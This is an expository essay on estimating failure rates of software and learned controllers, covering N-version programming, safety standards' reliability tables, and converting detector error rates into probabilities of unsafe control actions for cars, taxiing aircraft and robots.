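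Programs can fail together even without a common mistake, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each of two programs fails on a random half of the hard inputs and on none of the easy ones. Each program then has a failure rate of 0.5%. If their failures were independent, both would fail on 1 input in 40,000, but they both fail on a quarter of the hard inputs, which is 1 in 400 of all inputs. Littlewood, who helped develop this explanation, attributes the difference to how much difficulty varies between inputs.

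Knight and Leveson did not claim that N-version programming never works, since they had tested only one application, with programs of at most about a thousand lines. Les Hatton later estimated from their data that a vote among three versions would be five to nine times as reliable as one version on average. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have begun to experiment with many versions of a program, because language models have made programs cheap to write.

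Knight and Leveson justified giving every program a constant probability of failure by noting that they knew of no faults beforehand and had generated the tests at random. This is Littlewood's argument on a small scale, since the faults were fixed and the randomness came from the inputs. They also needed to give the failures probabilities before they could conclude that the failures were dependent. The experiment is therefore hard to reconcile with reading Leveson as holding the strict conceptual claim. It doesn't show that she has contradicted herself, because she and Knight chose the distribution of the tests, whereas nobody chooses the distribution of inputs a system meets in use.

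### Two standards that treat software rates differently

The rules on software failure rates differ between airliners and industrial safety systems. Airborne software usually has to satisfy DO-178C, a standard published by the American body RTCA. The standard sorts software into levels by how dangerous a failure would be and requires more checks where the danger is greater. As Daniels and Tudor quote it, meeting a level's requirements does not imply a failure rate, and engineers may not use the levels in a safety assessment as if they were hardware failure rates. RTCA also gives no guidance on methods that predict reliability from features of the development process, because the results of those methods did not deserve confidence when the standard was written.

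That is an epistemic reason. In the post that Tockey was answering, Littlewood suggested that the wording could even mean that engineers can measure a rate but don't try because they know the result would fall far short of what aviation needs.

IEC 61508, an international standard for safety systems in industry, also classes software failures as systematic, and Ladkin notes that it sets no numerical reliability requirement for software. However, one of its annexes, Annex D of Part 7, contains a table showing how much failure-free operation engineers need before they can rely on existing software. The standard has four *safety integrity levels*, of which level 4 is the strictest. Daniels and Tudor reproduce these figures for systems that act on demand:

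| Safety integrity level | Permitted probability of failure on demand | Failure-free demands for 95% confidence | Failure-free demands for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 300 | 460 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 3,000 | 4,600 |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 30,000 | 46,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 300,000 | 460,000 |

The 95% confidence column uses the rule of three at the stricter end of each band. For 99% confidence, 4.6 replaces 3. Ladkin's version of the table uses the easier end, so his figures are ten times smaller. Systems that run continuously need far more evidence. At level 4, the annex calls for three billion failure-free hours for 95% confidence, which would take a single copy about 340,000 years.

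Engineers can easily misuse the table. The annex recommends the approach particularly for operating systems, where Ladkin found it close to infeasible. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, tried to replace the annex with more helpful material, and their draft set off the argument on the mailing list. The approach requires that the software not change, that future inputs follow the same distribution as past ones, and that somebody noticed every failure. A textbook chapter, *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture*, explains why engineers can't relax these conditions slightly and accept slightly less confidence. Software contains many sharp choice points, so a small change in the inputs can cause a large change in behaviour.

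Statistical testing can show that software meets a modest reliability target. The emergency shutdown software of the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England was originally allowed at most 1 failure in 10,000 demands. Littlewood reports that experts thought the evidence supported only 1 in 1,000, partly because the tests had not been representative of real demands. A review of the plant's safety case found that 1 in 1,000 was enough, because the plant also had a simpler backup system without software. After licensing, engineers carried out extensive statistical testing, which Littlewood and Strigini say eventually demonstrated the 1 in 1,000 figure with high confidence.

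Aviation has much harder targets, often one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Littlewood, writing with Strigini in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993), agrees with his opponents that nobody can show that a new system meets such a target before it enters service. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA reach the same conclusion about software with several versions, arguing that no experiment could justify assuming that the versions fail independently at such low rates.

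Daniels and Tudor prefer to rely on the aviation standard's record. In nearly 30 years, they write, no airliner has been lost in passenger service because software developed to the standard failed to implement its requirements correctly. Littlewood and Strigini answer that this is itself an informal statistical argument. They are right, because anyone who infers from this record that the next aircraft will be safe is using a past frequency to predict a future one.

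### Inputs, outputs and training

A pedestrian detector with fixed weights (the numbers that training adjusted) repeats its mistakes just as the students' programs did, so its error rate also depends on which inputs it receives. If Littlewood's argument works for a program that mishandles one number in four billion, it also works for a detector that misses 1 pedestrian in 100.

Most language-model agents have a second source of randomness in their outputs, and they may answer the same request correctly on Monday and wrongly on Tuesday. Let *q*(*x*) be the probability that such a model's output is wrong on a particular input *x*. The error rate is then the average of *q*(*x*) over inputs drawn from the distribution *D*:

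$$\mathrm{err}_D = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\,[\,q(x)\,]$$

For a detector without random outputs, *q*(*x*) is 1 for the images it gets wrong and 0 for all the others, so the formula gives the ordinary error rate.

Two models can have the same error rate for different reasons. Suppose a deterministic model is always wrong on 10 inputs out of 1,000 and right on the rest, while a model with random outputs has a 1% chance of being wrong on each of the 1,000. Both have an error rate of 1%. If engineers run each model three times on every input and take the majority answer, the random model's error rate falls to about 0.03%, provided the three runs are independent. The deterministic model's rate stays at 1%, because it makes the same mistake three times. Most real models with random outputs probably lie between these extremes and nearly always get some inputs wrong.

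The difference matters in the fourth step of STPA, where the analyst looks for causes. If the deterministic model causes an unsafe control action, the analyst has a definite set of inputs to find and design around. The random model could issue the dangerous command after any input, and passing a test on one input doesn't guarantee that it will pass on the same input next time.

Training is random as well. Engineers usually start from random weights and present the examples in random order, so two training runs on the same data produce different networks with different mistakes. An average over many runs describes the training method, not the network that the manufacturer installs. Similarly, Knight and Leveson's programs averaged about 700 failures per million tests, but a customer might have received one that never failed or one that failed 9,656 times. Littlewood makes the same criticism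 of engineers who infer a program's reliability from the quality of its development process, since even good data about the process would give only an average.

If a car manufacturer installs the network from one training run in every car, all the cars share that network's mistakes. The relevant rate for the unsafe control action is the installed network's error rate on the inputs the cars encounter. Random variation between training runs matters mainly to engineers who have not yet chosen a network.

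### Mistakes that engineers expect

Engineers tolerate mistakes in a network that they would not tolerate in a program. When Knight and Leveson found a fault in a program, they could say what the program should have done and correct the fault. The requirements for SMIRK, the simulated braking system that Borg and colleagues studied, allow the network to miss up to 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres. The designers of a learned system know before they start that it will make mistakes, and they decide how many to accept.

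Network errors are also much easier to count. Littlewood cites a study of large IBM systems in which about a third of the faults were so rare that each would cause a failure only once in 5,000 years of running. Engineers can't estimate the rate of such a fault by waiting for it. A detector that misses 7% of pedestrians will miss about 70 in a test of 1,000, giving a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5.4% to 8.6%. Another test of the same size will quickly show whether the rate is stable. Networks are therefore a particularly poor example for arguing that software has no failure rate.

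However, errors get harder to count as the network improves. A detector that makes enough errors to count easily needs a driver or a second sensor to catch them. One good enough to be trusted without either would miss very few people, so its testers would again have to work from long runs without a failure.

Errors are usually harder to trace to a cause in a machine-learned detector than in a hand-written program, however. Knight and Leveson found 45 faults and located every one in the text of a program. In one case, the programmer had typed a single *i* instead of *j*, which made the program fail 1,297 times in a million. When a learned detector overlooks someone in a dark coat, there is usually no such mistake to find, because the output depends on a very large number of weights at once, and no engineer wrote any of them as a rule about coats.

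The engineers will probably collect more images of people in dark coats and retrain the network. Littlewood warns that even an ordinary repair can introduce a new fault, so for critical software it is cautious to treat the repaired program as a new one and count only the failure-free operation since the last repair. Retraining calls for even more caution because it can change all the weights. The new detector may recognize the person in the dark coat but miss a cyclist the old one recognized, so the engineers can't carry over the old error rate and have to test again.

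## How does an error rate become the probability of an unsafe control action?

Suppose engineers have tested a pedestrian detector and found that it mislabels 2% of images. A hazard analyst wants to know the probability that the car will not brake when a pedestrian is in its path. Calculating that probability from the error rate takes several steps, and most of them need information that the test didn't produce.

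### Which errors change the command

An error matters to the analyst only if it changes what the car does. *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray, 2021) uses an example small enough to follow by hand. A car approaches a stretch of pavement where there is a pedestrian, some other object or nothing. At each time step, a network gives the pavement one of these three labels, and the controller treats the label as true. The car must stop just before the pavement if a pedestrian is there, and must not stop otherwise.

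The network's test results form a *confusion matrix*, a table of how often the network gives each label to each kind of thing. With three labels, there are six possible mistakes. If the network labels a pedestrian "object" or "nothing", the car drives past her. If it labels an object or empty pavement "pedestrian", the car stops for no reason. If it confuses an object with empty pavement, the car still drives on as it should. A network that often labels litter bins "nothing" could therefore have poor accuracy and still label every pedestrian correctly.

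Engineers have to decide which of a trained policy's wrong commands are dangerous. If the policy steers 3.1 degrees where the reference answer is 3 degrees, a strict comparison counts an error, but on an open road nobody would notice the difference.

### How often the context occurs

Let *C* stand for the context in which a command is unsafe and *U* for the controller giving that command (or withholding a necessary one). For a single decision,

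$$P(\text{UCA}) = P(C) \times P(U \mid C)$$

The probability of the unsafe control action is the probability that the context occurs, *P*(*C*), multiplied by the probability that the controller does the wrong thing in that context, *P*(*U* | *C*). This follows from the definition of conditional probability, so it holds for any controller. Estimating these two probabilities is harder. Engineers can't estimate *P*(*C*) from a test set, because they chose how many of its images would show a pedestrian. *P*(*U* | *C*) depends on how the network performs in that context, which may be very different from how it performs overall.

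Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, give figures that show how different. They studied TaxiNet, a network in an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along the centre line of a taxiway. From a camera image, TaxiNet estimates how far the aircraft is from the line and its heading error, the angle at which it points away from the line. Păsăreanu and colleagues sorted the heading errors into three ranges, numbered 0, 1 and 2, and tested the network on 11,108 images:

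| True range | Images | Network reports 0 | Network reports 1 | Network reports 2 | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7,035 | 4,748 | 2,139 | 148 | 67.5% |
| 1 | 2,101 | 91 | 2,010 | 0 | 95.7% |
| 2 | 1,972 | 744 | 211 | 1,017 | 51.6% |

The network is right on 70% of the images overall. That is close to its accuracy in range 0 only because most of the images come from that range. In range 2, it is right about half the time.

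One unsafe control action might be "the controller does not correct the heading when the heading error is in range 2". The network reports range 0 for 744 of the 1,972 images in range 2, so if the controller sends no steering correction when the network reports range 0, *P*(*U* | *C*) is 37.7%. If the aircraft were in range 2 at 1% of its decisions, the probability of the unsafe control action would be about 0.4% per decision. If range 2 were as common on the taxiway as in the test set, the probability would be 6.7%. An analyst could not calculate either probability from the overall error rate of 30% alone.

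Even *P*(*U* | *C*) is an average, so for the braking car it depends on the mix of pedestrians in the engineers' tests. The worst case an STPA analyst considers has no frequency to put into the formula.

### Five frames and one pedestrian

A detector's error rate is usually a rate per image, whereas a car takes many images of the same pedestrian. Suppose that the detector misses a pedestrian in 2% of frames and that the car fails to brake in time only if it misses her in five frames in a row. If the misses were independent, the probability of five would be

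$$0.02^5 = 3.2 \times 10^{-9}$$

or about 3 in a billion. If they were fully correlated, so that a detector that missed her once would miss her every time, the probability would stay at 2%. The two answers differ by a factor of about six million, and the error rate per frame is the same in both cases.

The true probability is presumably in between, but not necessarily near the middle. Suppose that the detector always misses 1 pedestrian in 10,000, perhaps because of what she is wearing, and that its other misses are independent. These rare pedestrians would leave its error rate per frame at almost exactly 2%, but they would raise the probability of five misses in a row to about 1 in 10,000, roughly 30,000 times the figure for full independence.

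Testing whole encounters instead of frames would avoid the problem, but engineers would need more than 900 million encounters without a failure to support a claim of 3.2 failures per billion. That number comes from the rule of three.

Repetition raises the risk when a single error is enough to cause harm. A camera that takes ten frames a second takes 36,000 in an hour. If a detector raises a false alarm on 0.1% of frames and the car brakes at every alarm, the car responds to 36 false alarms an hour. Correlation between errors helps here, because if all 36 come from the shadow of one bridge, the car brakes unnecessarily once instead of 36 times. A designer can require several detections in a row before the car brakes, which reduces false alarms but gives the detector more chances to miss a real person.

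### When each command changes the next input

A fixed test set also leaves out how each command affects the next input. Theorists have studied this feedback most closely in *imitation learning*, where a policy learns to copy an expert. In the simplest version, *behaviour cloning*, engineers record what the expert did in each situation and train the policy to do the same.

A good driver who stays in the middle of the lane provides no examples of how to get back from the edge. If a policy trained on that driver makes a small mistake and drifts towards the edge, it gets images unlike those in its training data, so it is more likely to make another mistake, which takes it further from anything the driver did.

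Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell proved a bound on the damage in 2010. Let ε be the probability that the policy makes a mistake in a situation the expert would have been in, and let *T* be the number of steps in the task. In the worst case, the policy never recovers from its first mistake. If it makes that mistake at step *t*, it gets all the remaining *T* − *t* + 1 steps wrong, counting step *t* itself. Adding up over the steps gives

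$$\text{expected mistakes} \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon\,(T - t + 1) \;\le\; \varepsilon T^2$$

With an error rate of 0.1% and 100 steps, a policy that always recovered at once would average 0.1 mistakes per run, while one that never recovered would average about 5. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) attributes the square of *T* to the same inability to get back on track. *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (2020) includes an example where behaviour cloning does this badly, so no better bound can hold in every case.

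The problem can be even worse when the actions are continuous, like the angle of a steering wheel. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that in some tasks the error grows exponentially with the number of steps, and that longer expert demonstrations don't help. For example, a deviation that grows by 10% at each step is nearly 14,000 times as large after 100 steps.

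These are worst cases, and engineers have ways of avoiding them. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) lists several, such as adding noise while the expert demonstrates, or using control theory to keep the system stable. Another is to let the policy act and then ask the expert what it should have done in the situations it reached. Many experimenters have found this helps, although *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* proves that asking the expert can't beat behaviour cloning in the worst case.

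Feedback can also make a system safer than its error rate suggests. If TaxiNet gets the aircraft's heading wrong once, the aircraft drifts a little, and the network can still estimate the heading correctly from the next image. Whether errors grow or die out depends on how the aircraft moves, how the controller reacts and where the network tends to be wrong, and a test on separate images measures none of these.

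### Correct outputs that are still dangerous

All these steps start from the network's errors, but a network can also contribute to an accident without making one. Smith, Denney and Pai (2020), in *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components*, classify the ways a learned component's output can put a system into a hazardous state. They ask whether the output is accurate (close enough to the right answer) and whether it is the kind of behaviour the developers expected based on their tests. This gives four *hazard contribution modes*, and in two of them the output is accurate.

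In one example, a network finds the lane markings for a lane-keeping car. Its training data didn't include markings that road workers had removed. On a road with faint traces of an old line, the network may find that line and measure the distance to it correctly, and the car then steers into the next lane. In another example, an uncrewed aircraft has learned by trial and error to avoid collisions, and banking left is sometimes the best action by the measure used in training. But when two aircraft meet head-on, the rules of the air require both to bank right. If the uncrewed aircraft banks left and the other pilot obeys the rules, both aircraft turn towards the same side.

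An output can also be correct but late. Negri (2026), in *Runtime Safety Engineering for AI-Driven Autonomous Mobile Robots*, applies STPA to warehouse robots at Amazon. In one of his loss scenarios, 50 robots work in an area designed for 20, and the processing delay rises from 22 to 180 milliseconds. A robot moving at 2 metres a second travels an extra 32 centimetres during the added delay. It may recognize the person in front of it and still stop too late, even though no component has failed.

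To take account of such cases, let *E* mean that the network's output is wrong. Then

$$P(U \mid C) = P(E \mid C)\,P(U \mid E, C) + P(\text{not } E \mid C)\,P(U \mid \text{not } E, C)$$

Only *P*(*E* | *C*) is an error rate. *P*(*U* | *E*, *C*) is the share of errors that lead to an unsafe command, and it is small if most errors are harmless. *P*(*U* | not *E*, *C*) is the probability of an unsafe command when the network's output is correct, and improving the network's accuracy does not reduce it.

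One could fairly object that the lane-keeping network did make an error, since a line that workers have removed is no longer a lane marking. If the people who labelled the test images had been told to ignore old lines, the output would have counted as wrong. Engineers could therefore count an output as wrong whenever it would lead to an unsafe command, so that the test measured *P*(*U* | *C*) directly. But they would first need a hazard analysis to identify conditions such as old lane markings and crowded warehouses.

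### Calculating the whole chain

Several groups have tried to do the whole conversion at once. Păsăreanu and colleagues tried to calculate the probability that the aircraft would ever move more than 8 metres from the centre line, which would take it off the taxiway, or turn more than 35 degrees away from the line. TaxiNet's estimates of position and heading were off by an average of 1.2 metres and 7.9 degrees, but these averages don't show how often the aircraft would exceed either limit.

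Their model replaces the camera and the network with the confusion matrix. At each step, it takes the aircraft's true position, picks an estimate at random using the probabilities in the matching row, passes the estimate to the controller and calculates the aircraft's next position from the resulting command. For example, a heading error in range 2 gives an estimate of 0 with probability 37.7%, 1 with probability 10.7% and 2 with probability 51.6%. The result is a *Markov chain*, a process whose next state depends only on its present state, and existing software can calculate the probability that it ever reaches a dangerous state. This solves two of the problems above, because the controller in the model determines which errors matter and every command affects the next position.

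Păsăreanu and colleagues explicitly assume that the test images are independent samples from a distribution that doesn't change. Their model also picks each estimate without using the previous one, so it treats the network's errors as independent over time once the aircraft's position is known. On a real taxiway, fog or low sun could last for the whole journey and cause the same error at every step, so this more sophisticated calculation still has the five-frame problem.

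The same difficulty affects an added safeguard, which checks each image against rules extracted from the network and takes another picture if the check fails. In the test, 82.1% of images passed. The model treats each picture as independent, so three failures in a row have a probability of only 0.6%. But if the first picture fails because the sun is shining into the lens, the next two will probably fail as well.

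A table of counts can also contain misleading zeros. TaxiNet never reported range 2 when the true range was 1, so the basic model gives that mistake a probability of zero. By the rule of three, 2,101 images without the mistake are compatible with a rate of up to 0.14%, which matters because an aircraft makes many decisions on its way to the runway. Păsăreanu and colleagues recognized that their estimates could be off and calculated confidence intervals for the final result. Those intervals account for the limited number of images, but not for lasting conditions such as a morning of fog.

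Badithela and colleagues use a similar Markov chain for their car. They calculate the probability that the car obeys its rules separately for when a pedestrian, an object or nothing is on the pavement. This corresponds to calculating *P*(*U* | *C*). They don't calculate *P*(*C*), the probability of each situation, but add that anyone who knows it can combine the results into an overall probability. They also found that the network that detects the most pedestrians is not always the most likely to satisfy the requirements, presumably because the car must also avoid stopping needlessly.

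More recent work loosens some of the assumptions. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) builds a separate table for each environmental condition, so a model of a foggy journey can use the network's error rates in fog throughout. Calculating a single overall probability then requires knowing how often there is fog. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) derives a safety guarantee from sample runs, then checks it against data from the place where the system will operate, because the distribution of conditions there is unknown. The check is sensible, but it requires data from the new place before anyone can rely on the guarantee.

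### Unsafe control actions in a nuclear plant

Nuclear engineers have put probabilities on the unsafe control actions identified by an STPA. Bao, Shorthill and colleagues (2022) describe the method, which Idaho National Laboratory developed with several partners, in *An Integrated Framework for Risk Assessment of High Safety-significant Safety-related Digital Instrumentation*. Like Littlewood, they treat software failures as probabilistic because nobody can predict what will trigger them. Their examples use conventional software without machine learning.

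In the main example, a processor doesn't send a signal to shut down the reactor when the plant needs one. There was little test data, so Bao and colleagues estimated how likely people were to make mistakes while developing the software. They used a handbook on human error in nuclear plants. It has no entry for writing software, so they looked for comparable tasks. For example, they treated defining the purpose of the project as equivalent to a team diagnosing an abnormal event within an hour. They then estimated how many mistakes would survive review. To estimate what kind of unsafe control action each surviving mistake would cause, they used records of defects in five existing programs, including three databases.

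They estimated a mean probability of about 2 in 10,000. With other plausible values for human error and the quality of review, the estimate ranges from 2 in 10 million to 3 in 1,000, a factor of about 13,000. Changing the quality of review from "high" to "excellent" alone divides the estimate by 400.

Bao and colleagues assume, for convenience, that any defect left in the software is active. Their figure is therefore closer to the probability that the software contains a dangerous defect than to the probability that conditions in the plant will trigger it, even though they used probabilities because the trigger is unpredictable.

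Bao and colleagues have a different method for software with plenty of test data, which they tried on a pressure sensor for drones. Testers had found eight defects in 10,951 tests. Bao and colleagues counted each test as one hour, which gives about 7 failures in 10,000 hours (they also quote a slightly higher figure). Counting each test as a minute would have made the rate 60 times as high. Engineers had also chosen the combinations of inputs to expose faults, so the tests were not a sample of what the sensor would meet in flight.

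Bao and colleagues say that these are demonstrations based on very limited information, not assessments of real equipment. They used similar figures in a model of a whole plant to compare an older protection system with a newer design. For one type of coolant leak, the estimated frequency of core damage was about a fifth lower with the newer design. A rough number may be good enough for a comparison like this if the same errors affect both designs.

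They write that their framework has "no capability" to predict how often learned controllers will fail. One of their methods checks the source code for defects and the other examines how people developed it, but a learned controller's behavior depends mostly on its training data. Engineers can measure an error rate without knowing why the network makes mistakes, but they would still have to convert that rate into the probability of an unsafe control action, and the Idaho methods don't help with that.

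### Analyses without probabilities

Other analysts have applied STPA to learned controllers without using probabilities. Qi and colleagues tested DeepSTPA, their extension of STPA, on an emergency-braking system that had learned by trial and error. The unsafe control actions they list include "incomplete reward function design", where the developers forget to reward or penalize something that matters, and a network layer setting that discards too much of the image. Their suggested remedies include more varied training data and a more informative reward.

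Leveson and Thomas would probably call the layer setting a cause of an unsafe control action rather than the action itself. Qi and colleagues rate DeepSTPA as finding hazards and causes "comprehensively" and ordinary STPA as finding them "partially", but they are judging their own method. They also rate DeepSTPA as slower and more difficult. Their analysis gives engineers a reason to change the layer, but the engineers would have to measure an error rate to find out whether the change helps the car detect more pedestrians.

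*STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft*, by Bowers and Thomas, describes preparations for a test flight in July 2023 in which neural networks flew the XQ-58A, a large uncrewed jet. The networks, trained in simulation, controlled the aircraft's roll, its throttle and how hard it pulled up. The analysts treated them as a black box that "could do anything at any time" and asked whether the safeguards around them could cope. They assumed that any unsafe command might come and didn't try to estimate *P*(*U* | *C*).

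They found three weaknesses. Software on the aircraft limited the size of each command, but it didn't block dangerous combinations of commands. It also kept no record of earlier commands, so the network could have made the aircraft swing back and forth more and more violently. Another safeguard switched the network off if the aircraft flew too low or at the wrong speed, but the testers couldn't easily change its limits, or test it without reaching them. Finally, the remote pilot had no direct indication of what the network was doing, and the display could show "autonomy mode" when the network was not in control.

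All three findings would be equally valid whether the network made one mistake in a hundred decisions or one in a million. This is a good argument for the methodological version of the no-probability position, at least during a test flight. The analysis took 11 days over three sessions, including some training. By comparison, Hobbs and colleagues mention an estimate that traditional testing of an autonomous controller might take hundreds of billions of hours.

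The safety filter that Hobbs and colleagues planned for their formation-flying autopilot would avoid some of the weaknesses that Bowers and Thomas found. It picks the command closest to the network's choice that keeps the aircraft within a set of safe states, rather than limiting each command separately. The set excludes states that are safe now but lead to an unavoidable collision, such as flying at the minimum distance from the leader while closing too fast to stop. Such a filter can work however often the network is wrong, as long as the filter knows where both aircraft are.

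A car that has to detect pedestrians is a harder case. A limiter can block a dangerous command, but it can't supply a braking command that the controller failed to give. The car needs another system that can detect the pedestrian and give that command. If that system also uses a network, the engineers will need to know how often both miss the same person. Assuming that the detector "could do anything at any time" justifies installing a second one, but it doesn't help the engineers decide whether two are enough.

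Negri's analysis of warehouse robots uses a detection rate as a pass mark for one component. One of his safety constraints is that a robot must stay further than its braking distance from any human "at all times", which is a typical STPA constraint with no probability in it. To check that the robot's perception is good enough, he requires it to detect at least 98% of hazards over 50,000 test scenarios. As of March 2026 this was a proposal, with trials still to come. A robot could miss the hazard in 1,000 of the scenarios and still pass. Whether it would then hit anyone depends on how often people step in front of it, whether it detects them a moment later and what else can make it stop.

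## What if nobody knows how often each context will occur?

Suppose engineers have listed the contexts in which a car may have to brake for a pedestrian, and there are only two, day and night. They know from measurement that the car misses the pedestrian in 0.1% of encounters by day and 2% at night. The only thing they don't know is what share of encounters will happen at night once customers are using the cars. Even this small gap in their knowledge can change their estimate of the overall miss rate fivefold.

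### One detector, two miss rates

If *p* is the share of encounters that happen at night, the overall miss rate is

$$(1-p)\times 0.1\% \;+\; p\times 2\%$$

Test drivers mostly work in the daytime, so 90% of the test encounters might be by day. The formula then gives a miss rate of 0.29%. A fleet that works mainly in the evenings might have 70% of its encounters at night, and the same network in the same car would then miss 1.43% of pedestrians. Each increase of 10 percentage points in the share of encounters at night adds 0.19 percentage points to the miss rate.

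The analyst also needs to know how often encounters happen to turn the rate into a number of unsafe control actions. At one encounter per 100 hours, a million hours of driving contain 10,000 encounters, so the car misses 29 pedestrians with the test set's mix and 143 with the evening fleet's. If the evening fleet also works in busier streets and has an encounter every 50 hours, it misses 286 in the same million hours.

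The same arithmetic applies to any model whose error rate varies with the kind of input, including language models. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) cites scores of 90.9% and 55.2% for GPT-4o on two reading tests, so the model's overall score depends heavily on the assumed mix of the two.

### Operational profiles

Software engineers call the missing information the *operational profile*, the distribution of inputs that a system receives in actual use. John Musa of AT&T Bell Labs wrote an influential account of it in 1993. An engineer lists what people do with the system, estimates how often they do each thing, and tests the software in the same proportions.

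In *Guidelines for Statistical Testing*, a manual for the European Space Agency, Strigini and Littlewood (1997) report Musa's experience with one telephone system. A fifth of the operations made up 90% of its use, and a fifth of the faults caused 95% of the failures. Customers reported a tenth as many problems as with the previous major release, although the team had also used other quality techniques. Working out the profile required more effort than any other part of the method. For a typical project with ten developers over 18 months, it took about two months of one person's time, or roughly 1% of the total effort.

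A telephone company can measure use by counting calls, but new software has no record of use. Strigini and Littlewood warn that forecasts of use are often wrong for systems that work closely with people, because users find unforeseen purposes for those systems. Even adding a feature to an old program can change how often people use its other features.

Engineers also need to know how often conditions occur together, not just how common each one is. Strigini and Littlewood imagine a hospital database in which 45% of the patients are male and 10% are pregnant. An engineer who multiplied the two would test the software with 4.5% pregnant men. The same mistake is harder to notice with pedestrians. If 30% of encounters happen at night, 20% in rain and 25% with someone in dark clothes, multiplication gives 1.5% with all three. But people probably wear dark coats more often in winter, when the nights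 are long, so the true share could be well above 1.5%. A detector is also likely to do badly on those encounters.

How accurate the profile has to be depends on its purpose. Musa found that a rough one was good enough for deciding what to test and fix first. Strigini and Littlewood write that when estimating reliability, a wrong profile can in theory make the estimate wrong by any amount. Some authors claimed that engineers' likely mistakes would usually matter little, but Strigini and Littlewood thought there was too little experience to know in advance which approximations were safe. In the braking example, the profile matters because the two rates are so far apart. If the car missed 1% of pedestrians by day and 1.2% at night, engineers wouldn't need to know the mix of day and night, because the overall rate would barely depend on it.

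### Dividing the inputs into 62,500 cells

Day and night are crude categories. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, make the same calculation with very small ones. They divide the space of possible inputs into cells. For each cell *i*, they estimate the probability *Opᵢ* that the next input will fall in it and the probability *λᵢ* that the network will misclassify an input from it. The probability of misclassifying the next input is then

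$$\lambda = \sum_i Op_i\,\lambda_i$$

which is the day-and-night sum with more terms.

Their main example comes from a challenge set by Siemens Mobility. Each input is a point in a square and belongs to one of two classes, which could stand for red and green traffic lights. Zhao and colleagues estimated how close together points of different classes can be, then divided the square into a 250 by 250 grid, with cells small enough that each should contain only one class. To estimate *Opᵢ*, they smoothed the collected points into a continuous density, so that cells in crowded areas got a high probability. To estimate *λᵢ*, they picked random points inside each cell and counted how many the network got wrong.

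They repeated this with two more sets of points and, in a simplified form, with two well-known collections of images:

| Data | Error on the test set | Average over cells, all weighted equally | Average over cells, weighted by the profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points in a square, main example | 1.80% | 0.30% | 0.49% |
| Points in a square, sparse data | 8.00% | 0.80% | 0.83% |
| Points in a square, dense data | 0.79% | 0.47% | 0.52% |
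| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 2.35% | 10.66% | 3.65% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR10) | 8.53% | 23.81% | 23.44% |

The last two columns differ only in the weights. For the handwritten digits, using the profile divides the error rate by almost three. For the photographs, it hardly changes the rate, because no cell is much more likely than another. In the main example, it raises the rate, because the network makes most of its mistakes along the border between the two classes, which runs through the most crowded part of the square.

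The first column is harder to explain. Zhao and colleagues assume that the data they collected are a fair sample of use. If so, the test error in the main example estimates much the same probability as the weighted average, but it is nearly four times as high. The method's 97.5% upper bound is also 0.49%, so its calculated uncertainty doesn't cover the gap. A small test set or too much smoothing could partly explain the gap. Another likely reason is that most of the data fall in a few cells and the rest are empty. For an empty cell, the method takes the network's own majority answer as the right one, so a network that is wrong throughout the cell is scored as fully correct there. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that regions where the network does very badly would break this assumption.

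The method needs further shortcuts for images, because the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of pixels. Zhao and colleagues used a second network to compress each image to 8 or 16 numbers, then tested only the most probable cells, 170,000 for the digits and 23,000 for the photographs. At the speeds they report, this takes about 20 hours for the digits and 43 hours for the photographs. The error rates for images are higher than on the test sets because the method also tests slightly altered versions of each image.

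*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) develops the method further and states seven assumptions. Several are technical, for instance that inputs are spread evenly within a cell and that the estimates for different cells are independent. The most important one here is that the data represent the operational profile. Dong and colleagues say this may not hold in practice, because engineers usually collect similar amounts of training data for every category so that the network learns them all. A profile estimated from such data reflects how much of each category the engineers chose to collect, not how often it occurs in operation.

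The method was also tried on two robots. A simulated underwater vehicle had to recognize six objects, such as a pipe and a docking cage, in a virtual wave tank. The profile came from simulated missions and was fairly flat, so weighting made little difference to the results. A real wheeled robot had to recognize five traffic signs, and its weighted and unweighted results differed. An operator can't learn from either profile how often a robot will meet a pipe in the North Sea or a stop sign in Liverpool.

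Zhao and colleagues point out that the data for a profile need no labels, which makes the problem easier. A car can record how much it drives at night without anybody marking the pedestrians in its images. But counting encounters with pedestrians requires detecting them, and a detector that keeps the count will leave out the ones it misses. This hardly matters at a miss rate of 2%, but if the detector misses half the pedestrians in some context, its log will make that context look half as common as it is.

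### Getting by without the frequencies

Once engineers have some record of use, they can reweight the test results to match it, as in the braking example. Suppose cameras in human-driven cars record 200 encounters with pedestrians, 140 of them at night. The 95% confidence interval for the share at night runs from about 64% to 76%, which gives a miss rate between 1.31% and 1.55%. Two hundred encounters would be far too few to measure the miss rate directly, because only about three would be misses. For short logs, *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026), a paper on groups of language-model agents, starts from a set of prior beliefs about use instead of choosing one.

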